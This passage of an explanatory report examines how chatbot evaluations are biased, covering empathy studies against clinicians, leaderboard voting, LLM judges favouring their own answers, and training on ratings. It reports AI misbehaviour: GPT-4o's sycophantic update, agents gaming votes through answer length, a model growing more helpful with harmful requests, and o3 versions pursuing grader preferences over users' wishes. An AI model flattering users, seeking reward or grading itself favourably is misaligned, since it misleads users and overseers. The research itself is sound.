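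CHART also does little about the raters' independence. Authors have to report the number and characteristics of the "team members" who judged the answers, a phrase that seems to imply that raters belong to the research team. Authors do not have to say whether the raters were authors or knew the hypothesis, or to test whether the raters recognised the chatbot.

The CHART group suggests that researchers could use agreement between raters as evidence that blinding worked. The Hannover raters agreed closely on which answers were better even though they were not effectively blinded, so agreement is a poor test of blinding.

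### Following CHART without a registered plan

Some researchers who used CHART in 2026 did not register their studies. The three studies described here compared chatbots with one another, not with experts, but the researchers faced most of the same choices.

| Study | Registered plan | Did raters know which chatbot they were judging? |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | None | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | None documented | Names hidden, but citations left in |
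| Wang and colleagues | None mentioned | Yes |

The studies by Miao's and Wang's teams share an author and much of their method, so they are not separate evidence of what most researchers do. Both teams disclosed the lack of blinding. Miao and colleagues argue that they could not reliably remove every name, layout and turn of phrase that identified a chatbot without altering the answers. That is a fair reason not to claim that blinding would have been effective, but hiding the names alone would still have helped with any rater who did not recognise the style.

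Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did more under the same guideline in *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*. They hid the chatbots' names from their five raters. They also named safety as the primary outcome, so readers know which of the study's many scores to look at first.

Authors can also complete the checklist without having a protocol. A completed form published as *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram* has "N/A" beside "Provide a study protocol". Readers can tell from the form that there is no protocol to consult, but not whether the authors planned their analysis before they saw the answers.

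The 2025 protocol for testing chatbots in clinical consultations specifies 160 outputs, exactly one from each of four chatbots for each of 40 scenarios. This leaves no room to generate several answers to a scenario with the same chatbot and keep the best. If the researchers later publish results from 35 scenarios or add a fifth chatbot, anyone can see the change and ask why.

Changing a plan is not a fault in itself. The CHART group published its protocol in May 2024, then held three panel meetings instead of the planned two and widened the guideline from language models to all generative AI. Huo and colleagues list and explain these changes under the heading "Deviations From the Protocol". Their checklist does not require chatbot researchers to do the same.

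## What do the pooled studies of empathy show?

Many teams have compared chatbots with clinicians on empathy since the 2023 study, and reviewers have pooled their results. On average, raters found the chatbots' written answers much more empathetic than those of health professionals. But the gap varies greatly with who wrote the human answers, and the studies tend to share weaknesses that pooling cannot remove. The patients who had asked the questions did not rate the answers in any of the 15 studies in the larger review.

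### Two overlapping reviews

In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) searched seven databases up to November 2024 and found 15 studies that compared AI with health professionals on empathy, using questions or messages from real patients. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the professionals. The other two studies were both about dermatology.

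Howcroft and colleagues could pool 13 of the studies, all of which tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, models that OpenAI has since replaced. The standardised mean difference was 0.87 in the AI's favour (95% confidence interval, 0.54 to 1.20). They equate this to about two points on a ten-point scale, or a 73% chance that raters would find the chatbot more empathetic in a direct comparison.

The reviewers judged nine studies to be at moderate risk of bias, six at serious risk and none at low risk. In 14 of the 15, researchers measured empathy without a validated scale. All but one team said their raters were blinded, though the review does not discuss whether raters could recognise the chatbot's answers or whether any raters were also study authors.

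Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found ten studies and pooled four of them for empathy. Their average was 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). Three of the four pooled studies are also in the review by Howcroft and colleagues, so this result is not separate confirmation. The fourth compared ChatGPT with gastroenterologists on inflammatory bowel disease and found almost no difference in empathy (3.98 against 3.95 out of 5).

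The figure of 1.02 is also hard to reproduce. Howcroft and colleagues give differences of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15 for the three shared studies, an average of about 0.8. Adding a fourth study with almost no difference should lower this to about 0.6. Richter and colleagues estimated some missing figures for the spread of scores, which may explain the gap. They did not register their protocol or use a formal tool to assess bias, so the estimate of 0.87 deserves more weight.

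Richter and colleagues warn that some teams treated repeated ratings as independent. A meta-analysis can give such studies too much weight. Howcroft and colleagues seem to have avoided this problem with the 2023 study. Their interval for it, 1.67 to 2.15, is about what 195 separate questions would give. Treating all 585 ratings as independent would have narrowed it to about 1.77 to 2.05.

A study can also have many raters but few questions. In *ChatGPT vs. neurologists*, Maida, Moccia and colleagues (2024) had 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis compare answers to four questions. Five neurologists had agreed on each human answer, and the patients did not know who had written which answer. They rated empathy on the CARE scale (10 to 50).

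| Question | Patients who preferred ChatGPT | ChatGPT's empathy score | Neurologists' empathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling more tired in summer | 68.8% | 34.2 | 28.9 |
| A new lesion on a brain scan | 59.3% | 31.3 | 30.9 |
| Tiring more easily on long walks | 38.6% | 32.4 | 31.6 |
| Whether an antibiotic is safe to take | 38.0% | 29.5 | 30.9 |

Nearly all of ChatGPT's lead came from the question about summer tiredness. On the other three combined, the two sides' average scores were almost identical. Over all four, patients preferred ChatGPT's answer 51% of the time. More than a thousand raters can measure the appeal of these answers very precisely, but four questions provide little evidence of how the two sides would compare on others.

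### What the average hides

The 13 pooled results range from a very large lead for the AI to a large lead for dermatologists. In this table, a positive difference favours the AI.

| Subject of the messages | Who wrote the human answers | Standardised mean difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a hospital | Patient relations officers | 2.08 (1.27 to 2.88) |
| General health, Reddit (the 2023 study) | Volunteer physicians | 1.91 (1.67 to 2.15) |
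| General health, German website | Physicians | 1.44 (1.13 to 1.76) |
| Laboratory results, online forum | Physicians | 1.44 (1.12 to 1.75) |
| Thyroid disease | Surgeons | 1.42 (0.85 to 1.99) |
| Mental health, social media | Licensed mental health professionals | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.21) |
| Breast reconstruction | Plastic surgeons and other clinicians | 0.83 (−0.09 to 1.75) |
| Autism, Chinese consultation website | Physicians | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.99) |
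| Outpatient reception | Nurses | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87) |
| Internal medicine, patient messages | Physicians, nurses and other staff | 0.48 (0.16 to 0.80) |
| Lupus | Rheumatologists | 0.23 (−0.06 to 0.51) |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| Skin conditions | Dermatologists | −0.99 (−1.52 to −0.46) |

The simple average of the 13 figures is 0.89. Leaving out the 2023 study, which has the second-largest difference, lowers the average only to 0.80, so that study does not account for the overall result.

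The confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.20 describes the uncertainty about the average, not the range of results that new studies might find. For that, statisticians use a prediction interval, which also allows for real differences between studies. Howcroft and colleagues do not give one, but they publish enough to calculate it for the nine GPT-4 studies. The average for those was 1.03, with a standard error of about 0.16 and a variance between studies of 0.19. With nine studies, the multiplier for a 95% interval is about 2.36:

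1.03 ± 2.36 × √(0.19 + 0.16²)

This gives a range from about −0.07 to 2.13, so a new study of GPT-4 could have found anything from no difference to a gap larger than the one in the 2023 study.

Much of the variation may come from the human answers. In the five pooled studies that used answers professionals had posted on public websites, the AI's lead has a simple average of 1.31, compared with 0.62 in the other eight. Howcroft and colleagues identify only two studies in which clinicians were replying to their own patients with access to the medical records. The AI had a modest lead in one (0.48), and the physicians won in the other, the dermatology study. Two studies are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that clinicians who know the patient do much better against AI than strangers on a forum do.

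Models newer than GPT-4 have also received better ratings than physicians replying on forums. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated physicians' Reddit replies significantly more negatively than answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten areas. This comparison has the same limitation as the 2023 study, because the physicians were again writing on Reddit.

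### Why pooling cannot remove a shared bias

Averaging studies, like averaging raters, reduces random error but does not remove a shared bias. If the true difference were 0.50 and every study overstated it by 0.37, the average would be close to 0.87. Including ten times as many similar studies would make the confidence interval about a third as wide, but it would still centre on 0.87.

These studies share several features that could produce such a bias. Nearly all the raters were only formally blinded, as far as the review shows, and most gave a single untested score for empathy. They judged text alone, so clinicians could not benefit from a kind voice or a reassuring look. If raters tended to recognise the AI and mark it down, the pooled figure could instead be too low.

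Ruben and colleagues show how much the result can depend on the raters and the method. When laypeople re-rated some of the 2023 answers, the published averages and spreads imply a standardised difference of about 0.83. That is less than half the 1.91 that Howcroft and colleagues calculated for the original raters.

Reviewers can sometimes detect a bias by comparing studies that have a weakness with studies that don't. For example, if the AI's lead were smaller in studies where raters could not identify its answers, that would suggest recognition had inflated the other results. This comparison is possible only if some teams tested their blinding.

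### Which studies had the safeguards?

This report's count covers six of the 15 papers, including the 2023 study. It uses only what the teams report in their main articles, not their supplements.

Two of the five are Maida and colleagues' multiple sclerosis study and *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster and colleagues' study of a German website. *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (Chen, Parsa and colleagues, 2024) compared three chatbots with physicians who had answered cancer questions on Reddit. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and a Chinese chatbot, ERNIE Bot, on 239 questions about autism. *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (Yong, Tung and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's replies to 19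 complaints with replies from staff at a Singapore hospital.

| Study | Raters | Were the raters authors? | Guess test | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 study | 5 health professionals | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | 6 physicians | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| He, Zhang and colleagues | 3 physicians | Yes | Not reported | Registered, date not given |
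| Armbruster and colleagues | 64 patients and 15 specialists | Not stated for the specialists | Not reported | Not reported |
| Maida and colleagues | 1,133 patients | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| Yong and colleagues | 188 invited respondents | None identified | Not reported | Not reported |

Authors rated the answers in three of the six studies, one team had registered its study, and no team reported testing whether raters could guess which answers came from the AI. The six are not a random sample, so the other nine may differ. But none of the six can show whether the AI's lead was larger when raters recognised its answers.

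Having authors rate the answers does not seem to explain the chatbots' lead in general. Patients in the multiple sclerosis study produced one of the smallest differences in the review, and anonymous respondents in Singapore produced the largest. These studies differ in too many other ways to show how much authorship matters, but chatbots clearly can score well with outside raters.

The autism study used co-authors as raters and had a mixed result. The raters scored ChatGPT higher than the physicians for empathy (3.64 against 3.13), but they found the physicians' answers more useful and preferred them in 46.9% of evaluations, against 34.9% for ChatGPT's. ERNIE Bot scored about the same as the physicians for empathy and was preferred least often. He, Zhang and colleagues suggest that physicians may take more care on a paid consultation website than on Reddit. They also acknowledge that co-authors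 who act as raters may hope for clear differences and so give more extreme scores.

### Is length a rival explanation?

Chatbots usually write more than clinicians, and raters may prefer longer answers. In the 2023 study, the preference for the chatbot shrank when the physicians wrote longer answers. Other teams have tested this explanation more directly by telling a chatbot to be brief.

Howcroft and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Soroudi's team, in which medical students rated answers to questions about breast reconstruction. ChatGPT's full answers scored significantly higher for empathy than the clinicians' answers, but its brief answers did not (p = 0.125). This suggests that length matters, though the brief answers may still have been more empathetic than the clinicians'. The study was small, and the interval for its GPT-4 result runs from slightly below zero to 1.75 standard deviations.

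Chen and colleagues used a larger sample of 200 questions. They told each chatbot to keep to 125 words, the physicians' average. Two chatbots came close to that length, but Anthropic's Claude often exceeded it.

| Author | Average words | Empathy (1 to 5) | Quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 2.43 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.17 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.28 | 3.52 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.62 | 3.56 |

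GPT-4's answers scored 0.85 points higher for empathy than the physicians' but were only slightly longer on average. Length therefore cannot fully explain the difference, although Claude's longer answers scored highest.

However, even when the average lengths match, the two answers to a given question can differ greatly in length. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of at least 80 words for the physicians' answers and no more than about 22 for GPT-3.5's. The physicians probably wrote many short replies and a few very long ones, while the chatbot's answers were all of similar length. On many questions, raters could still have seen a 130-word chatbot answer beside a 40-word physician answer. A stricter test would match the length for each question, as Nov and colleagues did when they tested whether people could recognise a chatbot.

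The replies to complaints in Singapore provide a small test of this kind. ChatGPT's replies averaged 238 words and the staff's 76. Longer staff replies scored higher for empathy, but length made no significant difference among ChatGPT's. One unusually long staff reply, at 195 words, scored better than the other staff replies, but six ChatGPT replies of about the same length scored higher still. This is weak evidence because it includes only one long human reply, but it is consistent with the results from the cancer questions.

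Raters do not always prefer longer answers. In the Hannover study, ChatGPT's answers were more than twice as long as the physicians', and the raters almost always preferred the physicians'. But they were judging advice for other clinicians under a standard that penalised irrelevant detail, and they were not asked about empathy. Worried patients may welcome more explanation than busy doctors do.

Whether length is a confounder depends on what the researchers want to know. A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, creating a misleading link between them. The severity of an illness does this when sicker patients receive a different drug. Length is usually different, because the chatbot's style makes its answers longer. If the extra words make patients feel cared for, they are part of how the chatbot achieves its effect, and removing them would also remove some of the kindness.

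The features that Ruben and colleagues identified in the 2023 answers support this view. On a three-point scale, their coders gave the chatbot 2.41 for personalised, active listening and the physicians 1.56. For encouraging the patient to follow up, the scores were 2.71 and 1.61. Even a kind physician has little room in a two-line reply to acknowledge someone's worry, explain what might be wrong and invite them to come back.

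Length is therefore part of what makes a written answer kind. Researchers should control for it if they want to know whether a chatbot chooses kinder words at the same length, but not if they want to know which reply a patient would find more empathetic. Length is also a problem when the humans had no reason to write more, as on Reddit, because the result may then reflect their circumstances rather than their ability to express empathy.

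Raters may also mistake length for care. Researchers could test this by adding neutral medical detail to some answers without adding sympathy. If the empathy scores still rose, raters would be rewarding length. Extra length can also make a message worse. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024) had 16 primary care physicians compare AI drafts with replies from health professionals. The AI drafts seemed more empathetic but were longer and harder to read.

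### When patients deal with the AI themselves

The only randomised trial in the review by Howcroft and colleagues is a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues at an outpatient reception in China. Patients brought their questions either to nurses alone or to nurses working with a system built on GPT-3.5. Software converted the patients' speech to text for the model and the model's answers to speech. The trial's 2,164 live queries were the largest sample in the review.

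The system scored 0.79 standard deviations higher for empathy than the nurses alone, which is close to the average in the rating studies. However, the trial did not measure whether patients felt better understood. Laypeople and health professionals scored written transcripts of the conversations, so, like the raters in the 2023 study, they could not hear a nurse's tone of voice. A nurse also checked the AI's answers and could block unsafe ones, so the trial did not test a chatbot working alone.

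Two other studies suggest that success with single written answers may not carry over to conversation. In one of the dermatology studies, Li and colleagues analysed live chats involving Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. The human clinicians used more empathetic language overall, although the AI expressed compassion more often. The trial was not randomised, and the researchers counted phrases instead of asking the users how they felt. In the study of inflammatory bowel disease, Richter and colleagues reported that ChatGPT matched the physicians on single questions but scored lower for empathy on excerpts from consultations with several exchanges. They suggest that it may miss emotional cues that emerge as a conversation develops.

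Patients would also often know they were dealing with an AI. Ruben and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt more heard by a chatbot's reply than by a person's when they did not know who had written it, but the result reversed when they knew. A blinded panel's scores may therefore be a poor guide to how patients would feel about the same words in a clinic that discloses its use of AI.

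Howcroft and colleagues ended their search in November 2024 and Richter and colleagues ended theirs in March 2025, so neither review covers later trials. Richter and colleagues report finding no randomised trials, although Wan's had appeared the year before. They mainly recommend randomly assigning physicians or clinics to use AI or not, then asking the patients themselves about satisfaction and trust.

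## Do evaluations of general AI models have the same weaknesses?

Companies and researchers also use ratings to compare general AI assistants, mostly on helpfulness and sometimes on tone. These evaluations may have thousands of raters instead of five, but they have many of the same problems. Raters tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. Developers can test many versions of a model and publish the best score. When language models do the rating, they often favour their own answers. Developers also use ratings to train their models, so a bias among raters can change the answers people later receive.

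### Unnamed models and public votes

On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, anyone can ask a question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and combines the votes into a public ranking.

A determined voter can get around blinding that only hides the models' names. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports identifying models with more than 95% accuracy. Asking "Who are you?" worked over 90% of the time for every model tested, although the reply usually gave only the model's family, such as Llama. Arena blocks this trick by discarding votes when an answer names the model. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) found that software could also identify image models from the visual style of their pictures, even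 when the researchers did not control the prompts.

Someone who wanted to raise a model's ranking could therefore probably identify its answers and vote for them. But these studies tested deliberate attempts to identify models, so they do not show how often ordinary voters recognise one.

Voters who don't know which model wrote an answer can still see how long it is. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a language model from the same starting point, and people compared the resulting models in blind votes. In the 999 votes where one answer was longer and people picked a winner, they chose the longer answer 72% of the time. They chose it 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% of the time when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

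Formatting is also linked to votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after they allowed for the model and other formatting. That would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 54%. The increase in odds fell to 11% when they also allowed for length and language. The link was much weaker in conversations with several exchanges, perhaps because people who keep talking to a model pay more attention to what it writes. But users chose whether to continue, so other differences between the conversations could also explain this.

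### How a style-adjusted ranking works

Arena calculates its ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. An AI model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91%.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for answer length, headers, lists and bold text. With length alone, the equation is:

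log-odds that A wins = (A's rating − B's rating) × ln 10 ÷ 400 + *c* × *d*

Here *d* is the difference in length and *c* is how strongly length predicts votes. To find *d*, the researchers first divide the difference between the two lengths by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The researchers then express this figure in standard deviations.

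Suppose that model A beats model B in 64% of votes, and that its answers are always one standard deviation longer on this measure. This example is invented, but it uses the value of *c* that Huang and colleagues estimated in their second round of voting, 0.394:

- The log-odds of a 64% win rate are ln(0.64 ÷ 0.36), or 0.575.
- Length accounts for 0.394 of this, which leaves 0.181.
- Multiplying by 400 ÷ ln 10 gives an adjusted lead of about 32 points, down from 100.

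At equal lengths, A should therefore win about 55% of the votes. In practice, the researchers estimate *c* and all the ratings together. They can separate *c* from the ratings because a model's answers vary in length, so the votes show how much better the model does when its answer is longer than its opponent's.

The adjustment depends heavily on *c*, which is often uncertain. In their first round, Huang and colleagues estimated *c* at only 0.169, with an interval that included zero. If *c* were 0.169, A's adjusted lead would be 71 points.

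Adjusting for style can change which model ranks first. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, an NVIDIA-trained reference model scored 1,182 points and the best agent-trained model scored 1,161. After adjustment they were almost level, at 1,094 and 1,095. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places.

It is less clear that the adjusted ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven tests of ability that do not use votes. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with each test than the raw ranking did, although none of the differences was statistically clear. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an answer which explains its reasoning may be both longer and better. The adjustment may therefore remove part of what raters have good reason to like, as adjusting for length might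 in the medical studies.

The same difficulty applies to warmth. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds, after the site's operators noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. This would help someone who wants to know which model gives the best information, but it could remove much of what someone looking for the kindest model is trying to measure.

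### Testing many versions and publishing one

Selective reporting, which pre-registration addresses in research, can also affect leaderboards. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. They counted 27 versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

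*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports submitting the same model to LMArena twice under different names, to show what a developer could gain by entering several versions. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. They added that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for.

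The gap was probably noise, but a developer who can choose between scores can benefit from noise. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer submitted 27 identical models, the highest score would average about 22 points, or two standard errors, above their true rating. Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one would be genuine.

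Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the outcome. They disclose the affiliation, and their complaint may still be correct.

As of April 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let developers test several unreleased versions of a model anonymously and withdraw them. If a developer later releases one, Arena treats its score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the release. Luck in the earlier votes does not carry over to the new ones, so this should reduce the advantage from chance. The rules for models that are already public are closer to pre-registration, because once testing begins, Arena will not stop it and will publish the result.

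### When language models rate their own answers

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model to score answers instead. The model may be scoring text that it wrote, which would make it both author and rater.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured how much AI models favour their own answers, using eight current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice, then ranked all eight answers to each question, shown without model names and in random order. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. If the other seven place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the bias is two places.

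All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smallest Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

How often a model ranks itself above its rivals would be a poor measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other models also ranked its answers highly, and its bias was about one place. The smallest Qwen model ranked itself above only 18.8% of competitors, but that was still slightly too high.

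Hiding the names did little to prevent the bias. When the researchers showed who had written each answer, the average bias fell by only 0.09 places. The models seem to favour something in the text itself, such as its style or the view of a good answer it reflects. This fits the experiment by Chae and colleagues, in which models did not favour their own selections when they had no labels or writing style to recognise.

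Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting physicians' ratings, so they can show that models disagree about one another's answers but not which model is right. The models could also share a bias. In their ratings, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank about 1.3 places better.

Some self-preference is justified, because a good model's answers may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with mathematics, factual questions and computer code, where they could check the answers. On mathematics problems that only one of two models had solved, when the best rater chose its own answer, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the other model had usually made the mistake.

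Even that error may not be favouritism, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which solution is correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing the rater's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the rater chose the replacement just as often, it was probably unable to identify the correct answer rather than biased towards its own. With this control, about half of the earlier results it re-examined lost statistical significance. The study mostly used older and smaller models than Ansari and colleagues did, so the proportion may differ today.

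Stricter scoring rules do not fully prevent models from favouring their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models to mark answers against yes-or-no criteria that a computer program could check, such as whether a text contained commas. Some models were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failing answer if it was their own. Models also tended to favour others from the same family, so a different model from the same company is not an independent rater. A majority vote among models from five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

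Model raters can still match people's preferences well. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, WildBench, which uses a model to rate chat answers, ranked the ten agent-trained models in nearly the same order as the human votes did (a rank correlation of 0.95). This agreement is useful for predicting votes, but it is weaker evidence of quality because people and model raters both tend to prefer longer answers.

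### Developers who test their own models

A company that writes a test, runs it on its own model and publishes the score is in much the same position as a study author who also rates the answers. Outside graders remove only some of the possible bias.

| Evaluation | Who runs it | Who grades | What the graders cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | A leaderboard company | Members of the public | Model names, until they vote |
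| Compar:IA | The French government | Members of the public | Model names, until they vote |
| GDPval | OpenAI | Professionals in each field | Which work came from the AI |
| HealthBench | OpenAI | A language model | How much each criterion counts |

GDPval tests models on work from 44 occupations. OpenAI introduced it in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), saying it wanted to show how AI can help people with real work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on actual work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional.

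This design protects against bias much better than having a study's authors rate the answers, because the graders are outsiders. However, OpenAI chose the occupations and set up the comparison. In the first results, the best model overall was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which is some evidence that the test did not simply favour OpenAI's models.

The expert graders may still recognise an AI's work, and its appearance may also influence them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 beat the professionals on 14% of plain-text tasks, but on 46% of those that required a PDF and 48% of those that required slides. The layout may have impressed the graders, but the tasks in each format also differed, and the model may have been better at the ones that needed slides. These scores are from 2025 and are a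 poor guide to current models.

OpenAI also offers an experimental automatic grader for the 220 GDPval tasks it has made public. It costs less than asking human experts, but the rater is then a model, and researchers have to consider its biases.

In HealthBench, physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations, and a language model decides whether each answer meets them. OpenAI originally used its own GPT-4.1 as the grader. The criteria are fixed in advance, but a grading model could still score its own answers too highly.

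Pombal and colleagues found that models' bias toward their own answers could change a model's HealthBench score by up to 10 points. GPT-5, for example, gave itself about 4 points more than a panel of models did. The bias was larger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. This matters for studies of empathy because a model rater may be least reliable on the qualities that are hardest to check by other means.

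### When ratings become training

Biased raters in a study like the one by Ayers and colleagues make the scores misleading without affecting the answers, but in training they can change the answers too. A developer may have a model write several answers, collect scores for them and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from users or from a second model trained to predict people's ratings. If raters score flattering answers slightly higher than they deserve, the next version of the model will flatter more. Repeating the process many times can turn a small bias among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

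On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the episode, explains that OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of other training signals. Some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by giving them to different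 users. People can enjoy a flattering reply when they read it, even if it leads them to a bad decision later.

In *RSI Arena*, Huang and colleagues gave each AI agent the votes on its own model after the first round and three more days to improve it. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged its model to write more. The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. That model's rating rose by 172 points relative to the NVIDIA model, even after adjustment for style, but its scores on tests of ability hardly changed.

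People may have had good reason to want longer answers, since many of the model's first answers had been only a sentence or two long. Length was also not the only way to win votes. Another model gained 98 points without writing longer answers, and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra kept its place while cutting its median answer from 519 tokens to 305.

More worryingly, the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points in the human ratings while its score on a test of how much it helps with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents also had extra time and computing power, so the votes may not have caused either change. But the result shows that people can come to prefer a model that has become less safe.

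A model may also learn to aim at the score itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader favoured one thing and their users or developers wanted another. The versions came from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Later versions more often did what the grader favoured. The study covers one model in an artificial conflict, so it does not show how common this is in released models. If a model behaves this way, even a grader's unintended preferences could shape its answers.

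### Results that need no rater

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by measuring what people do after talking to an AI. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity. This measure didn't require raters to judge how persuasive a message sounded, so their preferences for length or tone couldn't affect the result.

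Blinding still matters when a study measures behaviour, because people who know they are talking to an AI may donate more or less than they otherwise would. The amount raised also does not show whether donors were glad they gave. A medical chatbot could persuade more patients to book an appointment by frightening them, which would look like a success if the study counted only bookings.

Tests with checkable answers need no rater, but they can measure something other than what users want. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, scores on a mathematics competition had a correlation of only 0.10 with people's ratings of the ten models. Automatic scoring can also go wrong. In the second round, the scores of the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash fell on the tests of ability, largely because it stopped giving its answers in a format the scoring software could read. On one science test, 1,435 of its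 1,584 answers lacked the required "Answer:" line.

### Many quick votes or a few careful ratings

Arena's operators have defended large public votes and developers' use of them to improve models before release. According to The Decoder, they said that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Public votes also cover far more questions than a panel of experts could, and the questions come from people who want answers.

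A quick evaluation can be more accurate than a careful one if its bias is smaller than the careful one's random error. Suppose people prefer one model to another half of the time. A careful study with 100 independent, unbiased ratings would typically miss that figure by about 5 percentage points, one with 400 ratings by 2.5 points, and one with 1,000 by 1.6. A poll of 100,000 quick votes has a random error of only about 0.2 points, but collecting more votes doesn't reduce its bias. If that bias is 3 points, the poll is more accurate than 100 careful ratings but less accurate than 400.

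Quick votes are therefore most useful when the difference between two models is large, or when any bias affects both equally. Two models that write answers of similar length and style are easier to compare this way than a chatbot and a hurried physician. A large sample can also reveal some biases that a small panel would miss. In the French data, the model shown first won 49.94% of the votes, so the order of the answers made almost no difference overall.

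The defence is weaker when developers train on the votes. A bias of 3 points may not matter much in a ranking, but a model under training can learn to exploit it, and the bias may grow. More votes of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the voters would like the new answers even more. OpenAI's A/B tests failed in a similar way. Users responded well to the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI released it even though a few testers had noticed something wrong.
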